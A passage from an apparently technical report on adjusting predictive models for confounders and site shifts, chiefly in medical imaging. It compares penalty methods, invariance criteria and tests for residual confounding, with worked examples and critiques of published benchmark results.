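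In both versions, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to these changes. On the anticausal data, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than they were with no penalty. When the link between sentiment and the outcome changed, the accuracy of the unpenalised models fell sharply, eventually dropping below chance in the causal version. Models with the matching penalty were more accurate than the unpenalised models after the change and somewhat less accurate before it.

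The third experiment used MultiNLI, where a word like "not" is often a sign of contradiction. Veitch and colleagues took the presence of a negation word as A and measured the lowest accuracy across the combinations of label and negation. The conditional penalty greatly raised this accuracy and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not improve on the ordinary model.

These results fit the theorem well, and the harm from the wrong penalty is particularly good evidence that the causal direction matters. But Veitch and colleagues created the links in the review data, either by selecting reviews or by using different thresholds for "helpful" in positive and negative reviews. This makes the causal structure of the test cleaner than it would be in most real datasets.

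The negation example also shows that an analyst has to think about what A means, because whether a word correlates with the label doesn't show whether a model should ignore it. In *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), reviewers tend to like pizza, so the word "pizza" predicts a positive review even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the reviewer's opinion. Adding a negation to "the pizza was great" does reverse the opinion, but negation could be equally common in positive and negative reviews, in which case it would not predict the rating on its own.

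It would therefore be a mistake to require a model's prediction to stay the same after somebody inserts "not". Veitch and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating the word as a sign that the writer intended to use negation. Separation then requires only that, among sentences with the same label, the scores do not depend on whether the writer used negation.

### Pneumonia, sex and small batches

Makar and D'Amour tested the penalties on 21,232 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, with pneumonia as the outcome and sex as the confounder. They left many healthy women out of the training data so that, as in the hospital example used earlier to explain weighting, 30% of the patients had pneumonia, 90% of the sick were women and 90% of the healthy were men.

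They trained a network in four ways:

- with no penalty for dependence on sex
- with the marginal penalty
- with the conditional penalty
- with the marginal penalty on weighted data, in which sex and pneumonia are independent

They then tested each model on six mixes of patients, in which women made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the sick and men made up the same share of the healthy. The prevalence of pneumonia did not change.

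The network without a penalty had the highest AUC on the training mix but lost accuracy quickly as the mix changed, so it had used sex as a clue. The marginal penalty made the model depend on sex in the opposite direction. About 79% of the women and 5% of the men in the training data had pneumonia, so the model could give both sexes similar scores only by scoring women too low or men too high.

The conditional penalty did better but left some dependence on sex. Weighting with a marginal penalty gave the steadiest results. This method was less accurate than the conditional penalty and the ordinary network on the training mix, but it was the most accurate on the mixes that differed most from the training mix.

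Makar and D'Amour also measured how much each model's error varied across the six mixes. The error varied less for models that came closer to separation, as the proof implies. The same was not true of marginal independence, because the model with the plain marginal penalty came closer to it than the weighted model did, but its error varied more.

A marginal penalty is wrong for the original data but works after weighting, because the prevalence in the balanced population is the same in both sexes. A perfect diagnosis then flags the same share of women and men, so marginal independence no longer conflicts with an accurate diagnosis.

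The conditional penalty also targets the right independence, without weights. But it splits each batch by outcome before comparing the sexes. A batch of 64 patients from these data has about 17 sick women, 2 sick men, 4 or 5 healthy women and 40 healthy men. The comparison among the sick depends on only about two men, so the estimate changes a lot from batch to batch. In a similar example from Makar and colleagues, a batch of 16 with a prevalence of 10% has about two sick patients to compare.

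The weighted penalty compares all 22 women in the batch with all 42 men. The two sick men get large weights, so the comparison is less precise than these numbers suggest. The effective sample sizes are about 9 women and 17 men, which is still much better than comparing 17 women with 2 men.

The usual estimate of MMD² is also biased upward because it counts each score's similarity to itself. Even when two groups have the same distribution, the estimate is above 0 on average, by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n + 1/m for groups of n and m cases. This sum is 0.56 for groups of 17 and 2, and 0.17 for groups of 9 and 17. The network can reduce this bias by giving all cases similar scores, which lowers accuracy without removing any dependence on sex.

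Makar and D'Amour found that estimates of the conditional penalty on training data poorly predicted its value on test data. They recommend comparing the estimates on training and validation data, and switching to weighting if the difference is large. But if a group is nearly empty, extreme weights make the weighted penalty as unstable as the conditional one.

An earlier experiment by Makar and colleagues on CheXpert shows how much the penalty adds to weighting. In their training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives the AUC on test data with the same link between sex and pneumonia and on test data with no link.

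| Training method | Same link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weighting | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weighting and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network's AUC of 0.71 looks too low for data with the same link between sex and pneumonia as the training data. Because 30% of the patients had pneumonia, about a quarter of all patients were women, and a model that knew only a patient's sex would have an AUC of 0.86 on that data. The network probably trained badly, so the comparison between weighting with and without the penalty is more useful. Both of those models reached about 0.86 with the same link, and the penalty raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.75 when the link disappeared.

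The penalty can help even when A and Y are already independent in the training data. Makar and colleagues trained models on bird photographs whose backgrounds were unrelated to the species. The models trained with an MMD penalty were more accurate than the others, both on similar photographs and on ones where the background was linked to the species. In their theory, the penalty helps by ruling out models that rely on the background, which leaves fewer wrong models that could fit a small sample well.

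### What independence does not guarantee

Veitch and colleagues say their requirements are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how large the gap between such requirements and counterfactual invariance can be.

Among patients with the same diagnosis, separation holds if a model flags half of the women and half of the men. Sex might then have no effect on any patient's result. But half of the patients of each sex could have anatomy that the model flags only in women, and the other half anatomy that it flags only in men. Every patient would then get a different result if their sex were different. Both possibilities produce exactly the same data.

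Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences limits the share of cases whose prediction would change if A were different. They also prove that, among models of discrete data that satisfy the required independences, the counterfactually invariant ones are vanishingly rare (they have measure zero). Enforcing separation therefore doesn't guarantee that an individual patient's result is unaffected by A.

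The model's error rates limit how many individual predictions could change with the patient's sex, as the algebra in the two-variable example shows. If a model flags the same share p of men and women with a given diagnosis, the prediction could change for at most 2p or 2(1 − p) of those patients, whichever is smaller. For a model that flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in both sexes, at most 20% of predictions could differ if the patients' sex were different and their diagnosis were the same. This assumes that sex and the image have no hidden common cause. Separation therefore constrains individual predictions more when the model is accurate than when it is nearly guessing.

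They also show that, for almost all causal models of discrete data, a counterfactually invariant function uses only the variables that A does not affect. So if A affects all the inputs, only constant predictions are invariant. This matters for traits such as race, which may influence nearly everything in a person's records.

The result does not rule out the causality-aware input X − 0.4A. This input is invariant even though A affects X, because the two effects of A cancel exactly. They can cancel because the linear example has continuous variables and additive effects, whereas Fawkes and Evans acknowledge that their proof covers only discrete models. Their result does suggest that such exact cancellation may be unusual.

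Independence is still useful in two ways despite this criticism. A model that clearly violates the requirement for its causal direction cannot be counterfactually invariant, so checking the requirement can still identify bad models. Also, Makar and D'Amour's proof that separation keeps the error constant does not involve counterfactuals. Even if every patient's result would change with their sex, a model that satisfies separation would have the same error rates among women as among men, and a different mix of patients would not change its overall error rate. Separation is therefore a reasonable goal for a hospital worried about lower accuracy elsewhere, but it is not enough for a patient who wants to know whether their sex affected their result.

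Answering the patient's question requires changing the input and seeing whether the prediction changes, as Veitch and colleagues did with the suffixes and adjectives. This is harder with X-rays, because there is no simple way to change the patient's sex in an image. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) proposes a way to measure counterfactual invariance in a medical imaging model after training.

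### Several confounders and other penalties

The MMD compares two groups at a time, so it becomes awkward when A has many values. With five scanners, there are ten pairs to compare, or twenty if we also split the patients into sick and healthy. A continuous confounder such as age has to be cut into bands.

Distance correlation avoids this. For every pair of cases, we take the distance between their predictions and the distance between their values of A, and measure whether the two distances tend to be large together. The result is 0 only if the predictions and A are independent. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) introduced a version that enforces separation by measuring dependence among cases with similar Y. Its memory use grows with the square of the batch size, rather than the cube as in earlier versions. On six datasets, it performed better than existing methods or about as well.

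Kavak and colleagues also extend the theory with a model of anticausal tasks in which A can be a common cause, a variable linked to Y by selection, or a consequence of Y that also affects the input. Separation removes the unwanted influence in all three cases, so the analyst does not need to know which applies. But the analyst still has to leave useful consequences of Y, such as fluid in a lung with pneumonia, out of the penalty.

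Their proof requires that nobody has missed a confounder and, as with weighting, that the data contain every value of A for each outcome.

### A comparison on medical images

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several of these approaches on three datasets. Each had two equally common outcomes and a confounder that matched the outcome in 95% of training images. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert X-rays, with sex as the confounder. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, on eye scans to which the researchers had added a noise pattern as the confounder. The third dataset used handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the confounder.

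Most of the methods split a network's final features into two halves, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting the confounder, and penalized dependence between the halves. Müller and Berens measured this dependence with distance correlation, with the MMD and with a second neural network that estimates mutual information (MINE). An adversarial method used a single set of features and trained a second classifier to predict the confounder from them, while the main network learned features that made this prediction fail. Müller and Berens tried each method with and without rebalancing, which means repeating images from the rare combinations of outcome and confounder until the two are unrelated.

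The table gives the average AUC, in percent, on test images where the 95% link was reversed:

| Method | Fluid on X-rays (sex) | Drusen on eye scans (added noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 64 | 93 |
| Distance correlation | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 85 | 98 |
| MINE | 85 | 97 |
| MMD | 49 | 82 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 77 | 93 |

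On the X-rays, the ordinary network did worse than guessing. Distance correlation alone hardly improved on it, but distance correlation with rebalancing did very well. This is what the theory predicts. The penalty was not limited to comparing cases with the same outcome, so it pushed features of the disease to be unrelated to features of the confounder, in data where disease and confounder nearly always occurred together. Rebalancing removes that conflict, as weighting did for the marginal penalty. This does not explain why MINE worked well without rebalancing.

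The poor results for the MMD are not evidence against the penalty of Veitch and colleagues. Müller and Berens used the MMD to compare the distribution of one half of the features with that of the other half. Two halves can have the same distribution and still be completely dependent, for example if they are copies. Veitch and colleagues compared the distribution of predictions between groups with different values of the confounder, so an MMD of 0 means that the predictions are independent of the confounder.

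Most of the gain on the X-rays came from rebalancing. Adding the distance correlation penalty raised the AUC by one point, less than the variation between training runs of about four or five points. The gain was larger on the eye scans, from 90% to 98%, but the confounder there was an artificial pattern. For a real confounder such as sex, this benchmark gives little reason to expect the penalty to improve predictions over rebalancing alone, although Makar and colleagues did find a gain over weighting.

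The methods differed more clearly inside the networks. Müller and Berens tried to predict patients' sex from the half of the features meant for the disease. They were right for 85% of patients after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, compared with 50% for guessing. The rebalanced network's features therefore still contained information about sex, though the network did not seem to rely on it much. That information could matter if someone later reused the features for another task.

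The benefit also depended on how strongly the confounder was linked to the outcome in the training data. For the digits, no method was much better than ordinary training until the confounder matched the outcome in more than 85% of the images. For the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

On the X-rays, training took 6 minutes for the ordinary network, 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing and 52 minutes for MINE. On the digits, it took 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing and over eight hours for MINE.

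## Using data from several sites when the confounder was not recorded

All the adjustments so far need a record of the confounder A in the training data, but often there is no such record. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) discusses a model that screens photographs taken by nurses for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. Its performance varied across 11 clinics in Thailand, possibly because of factors such as room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops that widen the pupil. Clinics do not usually record whether the light was on, but the lighting could be linked to the disease, for instance if nurses leave it on more often for patients who see badly.

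An analyst usually knows which clinic each photograph came from. The site can substitute for the missing record of A if the link between A and Y differs between sites. In the linear example, X rises by 0.74 per unit of Y at a hospital where A and Y have a correlation of 0.6, and by 0.50 at one where they are uncorrelated. The analyst can see from the different slopes that X is an unstable sign of the disease. An input with the same slope at both hospitals would be a safer choice. Two time periods can serve the same purpose, such as before and after a hospital changed its rules about whom to scan. If the correlation is 0.6 at every site, however, all the slopes are 0.74 and comparing them does not show that X is unstable.

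### Two kinds of invariance

Let f(X) be what a model computes from the input, such as a score or a set of features. Researchers have proposed several ways to require f(X) to be "invariant" across sites, and two matter most here.

The first condition is that the distribution of Y given f(X) is the same at every site, so that patients with the same score have the same probability of disease everywhere. This is the aim of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines IRM as requiring that a single classifier applied to f(X) have the lowest possible error at every training site. With a yes-or-no outcome and the usual measures of error, the best classifier outputs the probability of disease given f(X), so one classifier can be best at every site only if that probability is the same at every site.

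The second requirement is that the distribution of f(X) given Y be the same at every site, so sick patients have the same distribution of scores everywhere, as do healthy patients. This is separation with the site in place of the confounder, and it is the natural requirement for an anticausal task.

The hospital ward and screening clinic from the start of the report show the difference. Suppose each has 1,000 patients, and f(X) records whether a shadow appears on the X-ray:

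| | Ward | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with a shadow | 240 of 300 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Healthy patients with a shadow | 70 of 700 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Patients with a shadow who are sick | 240 of 310 (77%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| Patients without a shadow who are sick | 60 of 690 (9%) | 10 of 865 (1%) |

The shadow meets the second demand exactly and fails the first, although there is no confounder and the only difference is in how common the disease is. No other function of the X-ray would do better. For any value r of f(X),

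odds of disease given r = P(r|sick) / P(r|healthy) × odds of disease at that site

The ratio is the same at both sites because sick patients' X-rays look the same at both, and so do healthy patients' X-rays. The odds of disease are 0.43 on the ward and 0.053 at the clinic, so multiplying them by the ratio gives different results unless f(X) diagnoses the disease without error. Ignoring the X-ray does not help either, because 30% of patients are sick on the ward and 5% at the clinic. Enforcing the first demand would therefore penalise the model for using a good sign of disease. Under the second demand, the model can keep using the sign, and the analyst can correct its probabilities for prevalence.

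In a causal task, by contrast, an input that causes the outcome can meet the first demand and fail the second. In the earlier heart disease example, smoking meets the first demand because a smoker's risk was 20% in both towns. But it fails the second. In the town where half the people smoke, 91% of those with heart disease are smokers, compared with 53% in the town where a tenth smoke.

The conflict disappears if every site has the same prevalence, which an analyst can arrange by reweighting the patients at each site. If P(Y) and the distribution of f(X) given Y are both the same everywhere, then the joint distribution of f(X) and Y is too. Any f(X) that meets the second demand therefore also meets the first. But this also means that data from sites with equal prevalence may not show which demand is right.

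### A stable part and an adjustable part

The causes-only rule leaves a model for diagnosis with no inputs, because Y causes every candidate input. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, therefore look for something else that stays fixed across sites.

In their model, A stands for the unrecorded causes of the input whose link to Y is unstable. Another hidden variable, U, affects both A and Y, and only the distribution of U differs between sites. The prevalence of Y and its link to A can therefore change from site to site. The effects of Y and A on the input stay the same, as does the distribution, given Y, of the part of the input that A does not affect.

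They split the prediction accordingly. The log-odds of the outcome (the logarithm of its odds) at site e are

fₑ(X) = g(X) + Mₑ h(X)

where g uses the stable part of the input, h uses the part that A affects, and Mₑ is a set of weights specific to the site. At a new site with no labelled cases, the model uses g alone. With a few labelled cases, the analyst can estimate Mₑ and use the unstable part as well.

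One of their simulations shows how this works. The outcome is +1 or −1, each half the time. A stable input matches it in 75% of cases everywhere, and an unstable input matches it in 95% of cases at one training site, 70% at the other and 10% at the new site. If the unstable input matches with probability β, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that Y = +1 as

1.10 × stable input + ln(β / (1 − β)) × unstable input

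The weight on the stable input is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 at every site. The weight on the unstable input is 2.94 and 0.85 at the training sites and −2.20 at the new site. Predicting from the stable input alone would be right 75% of the time at the new site. With a weight of −2.20 on the unstable input, the model would predict the opposite of that input and be right 90% of the time. Only that weight has to be learned from the new cases, so a few cases can be enough.

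It is hard to find g and h without a record of A. Jiang and Veitch prove that, in their causal graph, g and h are independent among cases with the same outcome, because every open path between them goes through Y. They therefore train a network to predict well at each site in two ways, from g alone and from g with that site's own correction, and penalize any correlation between g and h among cases with the same Y. The absence of this correlation is necessary but not sufficient, so the network could avoid the penalty and still put some of the unstable part into g. After training, the analyst refits only the network's last linear layer on the labelled cases from the new site.

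They tested the method, ACTIR, on the simulation, on coloured digits and on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals in which the task is to detect tumours. The digits were low (0–4) or high (5–9), with a quarter of the labels flipped, so that shape alone predicts the label 75% of the time. The colour matched the label in 95% and 70% of images at the two training sites and 10% at the test site. MAML, one of the comparisons, trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. The table gives accuracy at the new site, in percent:

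| Method | Simulation, no labels | Simulation, 10 labels | Digits, no labels | Digits, 10 labels | Camelyon17, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 | 12 | 28 | 27 | 71 |
| IRM | 75 | 74 | 60 | 60 | 72 |
| MAML | 17 | 44 | 22 | 75 | 70 |
| ACTIR | 75 | 89 | 70 | 85 | 78 |

The results after adaptation are impressive, and the gain on Camelyon17 is clearly larger than its standard error of about two points. The digits test was easier than it looks, though, because Jiang and Veitch chose each method's settings on a validation site where the colour matched the label in only 20% of images. The link between colour and label had already reversed there, and an analyst will rarely have such a site.

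They also made the labels equally common at every site in all but one experiment. That experiment used photographs from four collections, and ACTIR was about as accurate as ordinary training on two of them and 1.5 to 2.5 points better on the other two. On PACS, which has pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles, ACTIR beat ordinary training by one to three points when the new style was art, cartoon or photo, but was three points worse on sketches.

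### Anti-Causal Invariant Abstractions

Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, enforce the second demand more directly. Their method, Anti-Causal Invariant Abstractions (ACIA), assumes the graph Y → X ← E, in which the site affects the image but not the disease. One network turns the image into low-level features that keep traces of both the disease and the hospital. A second network reduces these to high-level features meant to keep only the disease, and a linear classifier makes the prediction. They train all three together to minimise

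largest prediction error at any training site + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

The penalty R₁ grows as the average high-level features, given the outcome, differ more between sites. R₂ compares the average outcome predicted from the features with the average outcome under an intervention on Y. The measure theory in the title gives one notation for both interventions that fix a variable and those that only shift its probabilities.

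R₁ is a weaker condition than independence because it compares only averages. The published formula also averages over the outcomes before comparing the sites, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. For example, suppose half the patients are sick. If a feature is one unit higher at hospital A among the sick but one unit lower there among the healthy, R₁ is 0.

The paper also proves a bound on how far the distribution of predictions at a new site can differ from that at the training sites. The bound is δ₁ + δ₂, where both numbers measure how much the features vary between sites among cases with the same Y. The proof assumes that δ₂ also bounds the difference in prevalence, which is false for the ward and the clinic. The shadow has the same distribution given Y at both, so δ₁ and δ₂ are 0, yet a shadow appears on 31% of X-rays from the ward and 13.5% from the clinic. The theorem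 therefore also needs the assumption that prevalence does not change between sites.

Behnam and Wang tested ACIA on four datasets:

| Dataset | ACIA's accuracy | Best of ten other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Rotated digits | 99.1% | 93.5% |
| Positions of balls in simulated pictures | 99.98% | 74.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 84.4% | 65.5% |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The coloured digits differ from the version Jiang and Veitch used. The label is the digit itself, from 0 to 9, and is always correct, so a network can be right about 99% of the time from shape alone. One environment has 60,000 images and the other 10,000, the same sizes as the training and test sets. If the environments are that split, the method had only one site to learn from and nothing to compare it with.

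The comparison on Camelyon17 leaves out ordinary training, which scored 71% in Jiang and Veitch's experiments, higher than all ten competitors in this table. ACTIR scored 60.5% in this table but 78% in its own paper. The hospitals may have been split differently, but the competitors probably ran with poor settings, so ACIA's 19-point gain is likely too large. ACIA's accuracy on this dataset is 87% in the paper's text but 84.4% in its table.

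### Choosing the causal structure from the data

ACIA requires the analyst to know that the task is anticausal. Wang and Veitch had worked out what the alternatives are. They consider sites that differ only in the distribution of a hidden common cause of Y and some unrecorded influence on the input, where that influence does not itself cause Y. They prove that the causal graph must then belong to one of three families. In each, something different is the same at every site about the unaffected part of the input:

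| Structure | Example | What is the same at every site |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Diagnosing retinopathy from a photograph | The unaffected part given Y |
| Confounded descendant | Predicting a disease from many tests, some related to its causes and some to its effects | Y given the unaffected part |
| Confounded outcome | Predicting from a review's text whether readers found it helpful | The unaffected part overall |

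The first two rows correspond to the two demands above. In the third, f(X) must be independent of the site, which is marginal independence with the site in place of A.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method called SaCRL that chooses among the three during training. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Train a network to compute f(X) and predict Y from it.
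2. Measure how badly f(X) violates each of the three conditions. The measure, HSIC, is 0 only if two variables are independent. To measure dependence given a third variable, regress both on it and compare the residuals.
3. Turn the violations V₁, V₂ and V₃ into weights proportional to exp(−βV), so that the smallest violation gets the largest weight.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its error at the worst half of the sites, plus a penalty that acts mainly on the violations with large weights.
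5. Raise β gradually from 1 to 50, and at the end choose the structure with the smallest violation.

Increasing β gradually keeps the method from settling on one structure too early. For violations of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the weights are 35%, 34% and 32% at β = 1, and 81%, 18% and 1% at β = 50. In an ablation on simulated data, choosing a single structure from the start lowered the share of correct choices from 89% to 79.5%.

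The method works only if the right condition allows good predictions and the wrong ones do not. A network could satisfy any of these conditions by ignoring the input and outputting a constant, since a constant f(X) is independent of the site, both overall and given Y. Only the prediction error rules out this solution.

In simulations with three sites, SaCRL identified an anticausal structure in 68% of runs with 500 cases and 95% with 5,000. Behnam and Wang also built five tests from published networks of causes and effects, and SaCRL identified the correct structure in 75% to 95% of runs. None of these tests was anticausal, because their way of building them could not produce that structure, so the evidence for anticausal tasks comes from their own simulations.

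The argument fails for their other anticausal example, a set of coloured digits. SaCRL chose the anticausal structure in 92% of runs. But low and high digits are about equally common at both training sites, so a network that uses only the shape satisfies all three conditions, as the earlier calculation about equal prevalence implies. Behnam and Wang's proofs assume that such coincidences don't occur. For the same reason, we can't attribute IRM's poor score (21%, against 27% for ordinary training) to its enforcing the wrong condition. The scores of both methods also varied by more than ten points between runs. SaCRL's accuracy was 45%, the best in the comparison but worse than tossing a coin.

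On three standard image benchmarks, SaCRL was two to four points more accurate than the best alternative, averaging 64.3% on PACS, 78.7% on VLCS and 59.6% on OfficeHome. Behnam and Wang trained only a small network on top of a fixed pre-trained one, and they chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy at the test site, which an analyst could not do before deployment. When they retrained the whole network on one split of PACS, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. In Jiang and Veitch's experiments, ordinary training of a whole network averaged 78% on PACS, about 14 points above SaCRL's average with the fixed network, although they had also equalised the label frequencies.

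### How many sites, and how different

Two sites can be enough when there is one unrecorded confounder and its link to the outcome differs clearly between them, as in Jiang and Veitch's simulation. With more confounders, their effects can cancel at the training sites. Suppose a score contains 0.3 times the patient's age minus 0.3 times a scanner setting, and nobody recorded either. The disease has correlations of 0.6 with age and 0.5 with the setting at one hospital, and 0.2 and 0.1 at another. Together, age and the setting add 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 to the score's slope on the disease at the first hospital and 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 at the second, so the score looks stable. At a third hospital, where the correlations are −0.6 and 0.5, they add −0.33. An analyst who compares slopes needs at least one more site than there are unrecorded confounders, and usually does not know how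 many there are.

SaCRL's results also improve with more sites. On simulated data with the confounded-descendant structure, it chose correctly in 71.5% of runs with two sites, 89% with three and 96.5% with four. Adding a fifth made little difference.

Comparing sites can show that a model depends on a property only if that property varies between them. Jiang and Veitch suspect that ACTIR did badly on sketches because the art, cartoons and photographs it had trained on were all in colour. Similarly, data from three hospitals with the same make of scanner cannot show how a model will perform with another make. Some datasets do not record the site at all. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes that site labels are missing during training, because clinical data often lack reliable metadata.

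Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training often does better than invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. The available sites usually do not determine which features are stable, and the stable features may predict the outcome only weakly at the new site. A few labelled cases from the new site address both problems, and adaptation produced ACTIR's largest gains.

### Whether the structures fit real data

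Wang and Veitch prove that there are only three structures, but only for sites that differ in the way they define. Many hospitals differ in other ways. For example, if patients at one hospital come in later, the sick patients there have stronger signs of the disease. A method that requires the distribution of f(X) given Y to be the same at every site would then discard the signs themselves as unstable. Behnam and Wang exclude both feedback between X and Y and sites that directly change the relationship between X and Y.

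SaCRL can flag cases where none of the three structures fits, by shuffling the site labels many times and checking whether the smallest violation is larger than chance would produce. On PACS, it was larger for every held-out style, so none of the three conditions held exactly. SaCRL chose the anticausal structure when the held-out style was art or sketches, and the confounded-descendant structure when it was photographs or cartoons. Behnam and Wang present this change as a sign that the method responds to the data, and treat the chosen structure as the closest of the three. But the way people labelled the pictures did not depend on which style was held out, so the choice is not a reliable guide to the causal direction.

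Nobody has established that the image benchmarks are anticausal. Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that the causal structure of these problems is usually unknown, and take their method's good results as a sign that the anticausal structure is appropriate. Schölkopf and colleagues treated the writer's intention as the cause of a handwritten digit. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Arjovsky and colleagues hold the opposite view, that the image causes the label because people look at the image and then label it.

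To make the usual coloured digits, researchers take an existing digit, set the label from its shape, flip a quarter of the labels, and then choose the colour from the label. The shape is a cause of the final label, and the colour is an effect. Because the two labels are about equally common, the data would look the same if the label had caused the shape, so we cannot use a method's score on them to determine which direction is right. In *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) assume that the image causes the label and that a hidden confounder affects both. Their method reached 76% on digits with a reversed colour link, compared with 70% for ACTIR under the opposite assumption, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

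The same doubt applies to Camelyon17. Behnam and Wang call it inherently anticausal because a tumour changes how the tissue looks. The rule for medical labels given earlier supports this if the label came from a separate test, but if pathologists marked the tumours by looking at the same slides, the image caused the label.

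## Checking that the adjustment worked

An adjustment can fail without any obvious sign. A straight-line regression may subtract too little of the confounder A's effect, or a decision tree may recover A from tiny differences in the adjusted inputs. An ordinary test split reveals neither fault, because the link between A and the outcome Y is the same there as in the training data. On such a split in the linear example, the model using the raw input has an error of 0.45, and the model using the causality-aware input has an error of 0.58. An analyst who chose by test error would pick the raw-input model, which fails when the link reverses.

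### Comparing predictions among cases with the same outcome

In an anticausal task, a successful adjustment makes the predictions satisfy separation, meaning they are independent of A among cases with the same Y. We can test this using only the predictions, A and Y for patients the model did not train on.

The simplest test is partial correlation. We regress the predictions on Y and keep the residuals, do the same for A, and correlate the two sets of residuals. If f stands for the predictions and r for an ordinary correlation, the result is

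[r(f, A) − r(f, Y) r(A, Y)] / √([1 − r(f, Y)²] [1 − r(A, Y)²])

For the raw input in the linear example, the partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.74 × 0.60) / 0.538 = 0.48. The predictions are a positive multiple of the input, so they have the same correlations.

| Input | Correlation with A | Partial correlation with A, given Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Residualised | 0 | −0.38 |
| Causality-aware | 0.39 | 0 |

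Good predictions should correlate with age here, because older patients are more often sick. An analyst who looked only at the ordinary correlation would therefore wrongly approve residualisation and reject the causality-aware input. The negative partial correlation after residualisation means that the model scores older patients too low for their diagnosis. The model that uses X alone still fails after training on balanced data, because 0.66X has the same partial correlation with A as 0.74X.

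Chaibub Neto used this test in the simulations described earlier, where linear adjustment left confounding in many of the misspecified datasets and additive models removed it. The test fits a straight line to Y, so it could have shown some confounding that was not there. But additive adjustment leaves the curved effect of Y in the inputs, and the partial correlations still moved towards 0, so most of the confounding found after linear adjustment probably came from the failure of that adjustment.

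### What partial correlation can miss

Partial correlation detects only a trend, so if one scanner makes a model's scores noisier without raising or lowering them on average, the partial correlation is 0 even though the scores depend on the scanner.

It can also raise false alarms. Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, tested the version based on ranks, partial Spearman correlation, which analysts often choose for irregular data. It reported confounding too often when the simulated data departed even slightly from a normal distribution or a straight line. Spisak proposes a different test, which works as follows:

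1. Fit a smooth curve for how A depends on Y.
2. Shuffle the values of A among the patients many times, in a way that preserves this dependence.
3. Measure how much of the variation in the predictions the real A explains, and how much each shuffled version explains.

The p-value is the share of shuffled versions that explain at least as much as the real A. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the predictions and doesn't require retraining the model, but it relies on the curve in step 1.

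A high p-value is weak evidence of success when the test set is small. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 cases, the test nearly always detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 100 cases, it detected the same confounder between 17% and 54% of the time, depending on the other settings.

Spisak also applied the test to models that predict autism from functional brain scans. Head movement during the scan explained 11% of the variation in the original model's predictions. Regressing movement out of the features raised this to 36% and reversed the direction of the effect, while the diagnosis explained only 2%. ComBat, a method for removing differences between batches of data, left no detectable effect of movement (p = 0.59). Differences between imaging centres were still detectable after ComBat (p = 0.009), although Spisak describes it as effective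 against them.

When Y is continuous, such as a severity score, any useful test needs some assumptions about the data. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that any test keeping its false alarm rate at the chosen level for every possible distribution has no power to detect any dependence. Their result does not apply when Y is a yes-or-no diagnosis, because we can split the patients into sick and healthy and run an ordinary independence test in each group.

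Tests of whether weighting has made the confounder and the outcome independent can disagree on real data. In *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) trained random forests to detect Parkinson's disease from the phone recordings of 3,944 people, with age as the confounder. After weighting, they found no link between age and disease with rank correlation in some of the 30 random splits of the data, but they found one in every split with distance correlation, which also detects dependence without a trend. They recommend starting with rank correlation, which is quick, and using distance correlation to confirm any apparent independence.

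Residualisation gave the highest AUC in that study, above even the unadjusted model, but it failed the independence tests. The four features that mattered least before the adjustment became the four most important, because subtracting a straight line made them better indicators of age. This is the leakage that Hamdan and colleagues described.

The same paper warns against another common check, in which the analyst shuffles the outcomes among people of the same age and treats the remaining predictive power as the confounder's contribution. In the linear example, the average covariance between X and the shuffled outcome is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, but age contributes only 0.24. The other 0.18 comes from the disease's effect on X, because the shuffled outcomes still follow age and age predicts disease.

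### Why a causal task needs a different test

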